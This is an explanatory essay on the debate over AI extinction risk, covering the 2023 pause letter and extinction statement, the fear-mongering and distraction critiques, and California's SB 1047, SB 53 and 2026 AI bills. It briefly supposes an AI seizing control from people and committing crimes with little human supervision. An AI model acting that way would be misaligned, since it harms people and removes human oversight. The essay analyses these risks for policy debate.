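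Critics who want faster development also signed the statement. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, presumably objects more to Anthropic's support for regulation than to its speed. Opponents of the whole safety movement welcomed its division. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* described a quarrel between "Anthropic loyalists" and a "shutdown faction", and accused both of wanting power. These labels are hostile, but they describe a real division. Later in the month, critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI systems. The blogger behind thezvi replied in *AI #196* that the company had no plan at all.

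Money makes the quarrel harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field of AI safety and are "roughly its sole funder", and that this discourages researchers from criticising the company. "Sole" is an exaggeration, since Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the field with Moskovitz's fortune, although Moskovitz is also an early Anthropic investor. The concern is more justified for the future, because Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares and the offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If even a small part of what they give goes to AI safety, many of the organisations that judge Anthropic will depend on its success.

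## The 2023 warnings and the charge of fear-mongering

In the spring of 2023, two short public documents brought the idea of human extinction by AI into the mainstream news. The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest projects, and two months later the Center for AI Safety persuaded the heads of the leading laboratories to sign a warning about extinction. Critics accused the signatories of fear-mongering, by which they meant at least four different things. Some thought the danger was imaginary or far off. Some thought companies were stoking fear to win rules that would shut out open-source rivals. Others thought talk of extinction made AI products look powerful, or that it drew attention and money away from harms that were already happening. These accusations rest on different premises, so a person can accept one without accepting the others.

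### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It said governments should impose a pause if the laboratories could not quickly agree on a public and verifiable one. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general.

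The letter collected 31,810 signatures. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. The Future of Life Institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. It also admitted that pranksters had added false names because people shared the letter on social media before it was ready.

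No laboratory paused. Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and he launched it that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres.

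The request was also hard to apply, since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in a training run. It conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would help create the political will for them. In 2025 it went much further and asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

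### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

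Because the statement asked for no pause, law or money, AI companies could sign it without promising anything. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who had told the 2015 panel in Washington that it was too early to worry about superintelligence, also signed.

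Governments took notice of the statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking "very carefully" at it, and in November he hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. No one can say how much of this the statement caused, because ChatGPT was also spreading quickly, GPT-4 had just impressed people who had expected less, and Hinton had left Google in early May to speak freely about the danger.

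### A danger that critics call imaginary or remote

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on the day of the statement that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for even dog-level AI. Andrew Ng, who had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He listed bias, inaccuracy, job losses and concentration of power as real risks, but expected the benefits to be far greater.

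Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) gave a fuller argument that July in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but point out that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with electricity, chips and repairs. Before it could do without them, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene.

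This is a good argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against existential risk as a whole, which includes a permanent loss of control. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Checkpoints also help only if people stop at them, and companies that fear losing a race have good reason to carry on.

The essay compares the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive. The comparison fits anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. He may be wrong, though the dispute is then about the size of the probability and doesn't involve infinite penalties.

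The warnings may be mistaken, as LeCun argues, even if everyone who signed them was sincere, and companies may have exploited the danger for their own benefit even if it is real.

### Open-source rivals and regulatory capture

Some developers release open-source models, which anyone can run and modify, and this threatens companies that charge for access. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Marc Andreessen had made a similar accusation in June, using an old comparison with Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from it. Kantrowitz (2023), in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, likewise allowed that people might have reached their conclusions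 about extinction in good faith while others exploited them.

The best evidence for the charge of fear-mongering is Altman's behaviour in May 2023. He asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models, and about a week later he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules being drafted there. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told VentureBeat that the extinction narrative helps companies claim that they should make the rules. The charge also makes economic sense, because large companies can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than start-ups can.

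The pause letter does not fit the accusation well. OpenAI had the strongest model and would have lost the most from a pause, while open-source developers could not yet train anything close to GPT-4. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was known for publishing its image models, signed the letter. Altman told the senators that smaller companies and open-source projects should not bear the same burden as the leading laboratories. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak about the threat, which did not fit a conspiracy of big technology companies.

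The accusers also had interests. Meta was publishing its Llama models openly, and Andreessen's firm was investing in AI start-ups. A rule can both make people safer and protect established firms, so neither side's interests determine whether it is a good rule. Regulatory capture is therefore possible whether or not the danger is real. Later critics, especially in 2026, went further and claimed that companies had invented the danger, which is much harder to reconcile with warnings from people who had nothing to sell.

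### Extinction as advertising

On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion seemed to fit the rise in funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material), which grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion.

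*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this rise. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and worried people. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral source, but the timing supports its explanation. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, before either public warning. Still, talk of extinction could have added to a boom that ChatGPT started, and nobody has separated the two effects.

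This accusation also contradicts the worry of 2015, that warnings would dry up AI funding, unless the two concern different funders.

Thomas Dietterich, who had drawn attention to how the risk organisations raise money, also told VentureBeat that researchers like him get funding by convincing governments and companies that better AI will bring benefits. His suspicion about fundraising is least convincing for the Future of Life Institute, which reported an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021 and had little need to raise money through a letter about GPT-4. It is more plausible for smaller organisations that depend on new grants. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget that there is "a lot of sincere belief" among people who worry about extinction, which counts against the charge of lying, although sincere warnings can still serve as advertising.

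### Attention and money for present harms

AI ethics researchers complained instead that talk of extinction drew attention away from other problems with AI. Timnit Gebru compared the constant talk to a cyberattack that floods a website with traffic so that nobody else can get in. Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research laboratory Cohere for AI, said it displaced "visibility and resources" for people trying to fix the models that millions already used. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told VentureBeat that research funding and attention are limited, even though the supply of worry is infinite. He said the people who lose out are often from marginalised communities, because they or people close to them have already been harmed by AI.

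Hooker also said that existential risk was a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference in May 2023, where the few people who discussed it felt marginalised. This supports her claim that the public had a false picture of the profession, but it also suggests that extinction risk did not yet take up much of the profession's research time.

Richards and colleagues argued that concern about extinction could do harm because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. Even a law aimed at both extinction and existing harms might address one of them badly. For example, restricting the release of open models might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They asked for research on extinction to rank below problems that already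 exist, not for it to stop.

Several institutions agreed. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called fearmongering narratives about existential risk "not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe. The same paper argues that even the usual lists of immediate harms neglect poorer countries, citing misinformation in Kenya as an example.

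Both 2023 documents acknowledged present harms. The pause letter's first questions were about propaganda and jobs, and it cited the paper on large language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and other critics nonetheless rejected the letter as sensationalist. The letter also cited Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute said it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI.

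Swoboda and colleagues set the complaint out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. To establish both premises, critics would have to show that each effect exists, that talk of extinction causes it and that it leaves less attention or money for present harms. Most people who made the accusation in 2023, and most who denied it, offered little evidence on the last two points.

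### What happened to laws, searches and grants in 2023

In late 2023 an AI governance analyst, who felt closer to the existential-risk side, examined five kinds of evidence.

Policymakers gave present harms varying amounts of attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were the best place to address the other problems.

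The analyst then used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about other topics, controlling for overall interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in existential-risk searches reduced searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 standard deviations. These estimates depend on the doubtful assumption that nothing else influenced both kinds of search. Copyright is also a poor measure, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

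The third kind of evidence was Twitter follower counts. Prominent critics of AI's present harms gained followers faster during and after the wave of coverage. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, and the linguist Emily Bender both saw sudden jumps. Journalists writing about extinction probably wanted an opposing view, so the controversy may have brought these critics more attention.

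Grants are the most direct evidence on the complaint about money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but a few months is too short to reveal a slow loss of interest. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may also have planned some of this funding before the warnings.

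The last kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. The analyst gave the comparison little weight because most environmentalists care about all of these problems, while many AI ethics researchers think extinction by AI is fiction.

The analyst concluded that the argument about distraction was mostly about the size of the risks. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would be odd to say that attention to that risk distracts from biased hiring software. If the chance is negligible, almost any public money spent on it is wasted, even if no ethics researcher loses a grant. The complaint about distraction therefore relies heavily on the claim that the danger is imaginary or remote, which its supporters have to defend.

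### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for sex and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

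Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on the existential risks of AI, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

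The headlines about extinction worked as intended. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that the same headlines would lower people's ratings of immediate risks. They had these effects:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
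|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjusted values account for the study's many hypotheses.

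Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction argument predicts, and the only effect that clearly passes the usual test is an increase in concern. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, supports the argument but narrowly misses the test. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce that fall. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that any true fall in perceived impact was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

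This is strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make readers forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about institutions. The participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas a newspaper may have room for only one story about AI, and a parliamentary committee may have time for only one inquiry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. Hoes was more careful than her paper's title when she said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

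Warning about extinction may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work in campaigning and policy, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They reported that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. They also argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

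### The critics' case in 2024 and 2025

Ng returned to the subject at Halloween 2024 in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He listed what people could gain from "doomsaying": burdens on competitors, investor interest, cheap publicity, the chance to play the saviour, and business for firms that help others comply with new rules. He also gave a psychological explanation that requires no plan, in which someone gets attention for a mild warning, makes a stronger one, and then feels obliged to remain consistent.

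That may well describe some people, but anyone who becomes famous for dismissing the danger can gain the same rewards. Ng also admitted that it is hard to guess a particular person's motives, and said he preferred to argue about the effects of policies. This was more careful than his accusation the year before, although most of his letter is about motives.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risk seriously, but object to treating AGI as inevitable and to the influence of the people who do. They wrote their position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They note that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that one of its fellowships placed a policy specialist with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's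 work on AI. These examples show that the movement had access to power, a more concrete complaint than the general one about attention, but not that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes. This argument applies to a vague concern about the distant future, but the pause letter asked companies to immediately stop their most valuable projects, which would have been expensive.

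Their deeper objection is that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people gives a result that outweighs anything that matters only today, including human rights. They conclude that the two sides will stay at odds as long as one of them calculates this way. But the case for caring about extinction does not depend on future generations, since a 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Not all funders let extinction override everything else, either. Open Philanthropy, for example, has also spent heavily on global health. The critics' objection to the 1% itself is stronger, because putting experts' guesses into an equation does not make them more reliable.

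## California's SB 1047 and the claim that safety rules would harm research

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters. It was the first specific bill the two sides fought over. The open letters of 2023 were too general to test, but SB 1047 set out thresholds, duties and penalties, so anyone could check claims about it against its text. Opponents predicted that it would deprive academic research of resources, end the open release of models, drive start-ups out of California and send developers to prison. Both houses of the legislature passed it by large majorities that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

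### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

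The three cases below use invented figures and assume that 10²⁴ operations cost $1 million.

| Developer | Operations | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory training its own model | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2 million | No. Both figures are a fiftieth of the threshold |
| Start-up fine-tuning a covered model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | No. It uses a sixth of the operations and half the money |
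| Large company training a frontier model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes. Both figures are twice the threshold |

The bill would have applied to the university only if it had spent fifty times as much. A public university was probably exempt whatever it spent, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization".

The minimum cost would also have protected smaller developers as computing became cheaper. If the price of computing halved, a laboratory could use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for $75 million and remain exempt. People who worried about the danger had reason to dislike this, because lower training costs do not make a model safer.

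The bill as introduced in February was broader than later versions. It set no minimum cost for covered models and included smaller models that developers could expect to perform about as well as the best large ones, so a university might eventually have built a covered model on an ordinary budget. Critics of the February draft therefore had better grounds for concern than those who still made the same claims in August.

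### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety protocol. It had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

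The bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. It would have barred the developer from punishing employees who warned the state about a danger.

The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered equally destructive crimes by an AI acting with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The text does not use the word "extinction", although many of the bill's supporters feared human extinction.

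To hold a developer liable after a disaster, the Attorney General had to show that the company had broken one of its duties. In judging whether it had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its precautions with those of similar companies. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the $200 million model in the table, those maximums are $20 million and $60 million. The court could also award damages, which would probably have been much larger after a catastrophe.

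### Supporters and opponents

In California, an outside group that champions a bill is called its sponsor. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office lists three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; the youth-led group Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, which wanted to curb the power of large technology companies.

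Geoffrey Hinton called the bill "very sensible" and said the risks needed "legislation with real teeth". Yoshua Bengio defended it in *Fortune*. Elon Musk wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, even though xAI was likely to train covered models. Anthropic asked for changes in July. After Wiener made many of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill.

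The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led much of the opposition and argued that shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of pictures helped start the modern AI boom, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. Andrew Ng thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Yann LeCun blamed the bill on a few "delusional" think tanks that believed in existential risk.

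OpenAI opposed the bill in August, warning that it could slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It wanted the federal government to set such rules instead. Google and Meta also objected. Opposition from these three companies counts against the view that the bill was regulatory capture, meant to protect companies like them from competition.

Some people on both sides had a financial interest. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had helped to start Gray Swan, a company that assesses AI risks and might have sold audits under the bill. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out, and told TechCrunch he did so "to send a clear signal". Li had co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

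### Prison

Until August the bill required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying with it, so a developer who deliberately lied to the state could in theory have gone to prison. No version of the bill would have jailed developers for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their model, though some opponents claimed it would. Wiener complained about this claim in an open letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in July.

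Senator Scott Wiener removed the perjury clause on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill created no new criminal liability, though existing law on giving false documents to public agencies still applied. The claim that developers could go to prison under the bill was badly exaggerated before the amendments and had no basis in the bill afterwards.

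### Academic research

The thresholds excluded any model that a university was likely to train. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, preferably at the University of California. The cluster might have helped academics considerably, but it depended on the legislature funding it later.

Li's better argument was that the bill would harm research indirectly. Few universities can afford to train a large model, so academics study and modify the ones that companies release. If the bill had discouraged companies from releasing models, it would have hurt research even without regulating universities. The academic objection therefore depends largely on whether the bill would have stopped open release.

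### Open-source models

The final text's shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that the developer controlled. Some critics thought it would force developers to put a kill switch in every copy of an open model, but an analysis for the California State Assembly said that the open-source community could "rest easy" on this point. The analysis also said that the bill did not create a licensing system.

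The duty to take reasonable care was a more serious problem. A company that releases a model openly cannot recall it, and other people can often remove its safeguards cheaply. The bill required the company to consider what modified copies might do, so its lawyers might well have advised against releasing a very capable model. That would have been the right decision if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but lawyers might also have blocked the release of safe models because nobody could be sure they were safe.

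The August amendments eased this problem. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, and made clear that a developer was responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. They also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Calvin emphasised that no agency could lower this minimum, so the bill could never impose duties on small projects.

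Existing open models were also below the threshold. Meta reported that Llama 3.1, its largest open model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half of the 10²⁶ in the bill. The prediction that SB 1047 would end open-source release was therefore wrong for the models of 2024, though it might have been right for some of their successors.

### Start-ups

An ordinary start-up would have had no duties under the bill, so it would have gained nothing by leaving California. Moving would not necessarily have helped a larger company either, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based. Wiener argued that companies doing business in California would have to comply wherever their headquarters were.

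A few start-ups are rich enough to train frontier models. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it was about three months old. A company like that might have had to pay for audits and lawyers before it had any customers, but the cost would have been small for a developer that spends more than $100 million on a single training run. Founders might also have left California because they believed exaggerated accounts of the bill, in which case its opponents would have helped cause the exodus they predicted.

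The California Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, still opposed the bill after the amendments. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Wiener also lost some support among advocates of regulation because of the amendments. The Transparency Coalition, which had admired the original bill, wrote in Tech Policy Press that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". It regretted the loss of the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would have enforced the rules.

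### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom left out the opponents' most dramatic claims and argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large system doing basic tasks would face the same strict rules as one making critical decisions. He wanted any law to draw on evidence about how AI was developing.

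Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He mentioned harm to innovation only in passing. The California Chamber of Commerce put it more strongly in a statement on its website, which thanked him and said that the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk".

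Newsom had a point that the cost of training is a crude measure of danger. But a law that also covered small, dangerous models would have applied to more universities and start-ups, the developers that the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

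### SB 53, a milder law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend guardrails. The group included Li, one of SB 1047's best-known opponents. In its June 2025 report, the group wrote that AI capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto and recommended more transparency and independent scrutiny, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. The report helped make the case for a successor bill.

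Wiener also wrote the successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophic risks. According to Value The Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*, these are risks of at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties. *Newsom signs bill specifically targeting a handful of Bay Area tech giants* reports that most start-ups are exempt and that companies with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

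The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their precautions, while SB 1047 would have let the state sue them for taking too few. SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It still uses computing power to decide which models count as frontier models, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on large ones.

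Anthropic backed SB 53 but OpenAI did not endorse it, Fortune (2025) reported. A few weeks before Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sent him a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), noting that the AI sector was adding billions of dollars to the state budget. Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed up to a similar framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, PYMNTS reported.

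### The laws of September 2026

In 2024 OpenAI argued that frontier safety rules should come from the federal government, but by the summer of 2026 it had changed its approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He hoped matching state laws would add up to a national standard, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

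On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills that had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, that day. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic had backed both in August.

SB 813 covers organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving these organisations. They must be independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay them a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

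California's newer law, SB 813, is much weaker than SB 1047 on audits. It does not require any developer to hire an assessor, while SB 1047 would have made annual audits compulsory from 2026. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the newer law as a first step towards more compulsory audits.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, if an approved body had certified a model that later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators dropped this presumption. They also dropped a proposed state commission, which Gizmodo mistakenly reported as part of the law. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

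Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider the bills it had not previously endorsed. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but the company declined to endorse that bill in 2025, so its support must have come later.

A news article that Encode, formerly Encode Justice, posted in July 2026 offers a less flattering explanation. It described OpenAI's strategy as co-opting the state laws it could not defeat, and noted that the laws it favoured were generally milder than safety advocates wanted. SB 813 is mild in this sense, because it places no burden on developers unless they choose to take part. But Lehane also called for compulsory national rules, with independent assessments of the leading laboratories, which would place a much greater burden on OpenAI. Both explanations could be true,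 since a company may take a danger more seriously and still prefer the mildest law on offer.

### Whether AI investment left California

Newsom said in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors attributed the count to *Forbes* in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The state gave the same figure when Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, though officials may have repeated an old count. His office also claimed that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. Investors knew for most of that year that SB 1047 might become law, and that prospect evidently did not deter them.

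These figures are all older than SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they cannot show whether that law drove investment away.

These figures don't show a loss of investment, but they are a weak test of what opponents predicted in 2024, because SB 1047 never took effect and SB 53 left out the duties opponents disliked most. The totals also depend heavily on a few very large companies, so dozens of small start-ups could leave California without much effect on its share of the money. A better test would compare the share of new AI companies that chose California before and after January 2026, counting each company once, however much it had raised.

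## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the reaction to them

None of the Californian bills would have required a company to develop AI more slowly. People outside the industry had asked for a slowdown in the pause letter of 2023, and MIRI then called for a much more radical one. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and in September Anthropic's chief executive wrote that it was time to do so.

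### MIRI's call for a worldwide halt

For most of its history, MIRI tried to work out how to make AGI safe. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come before research, because the institute's leaders thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That May, MIRI said its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

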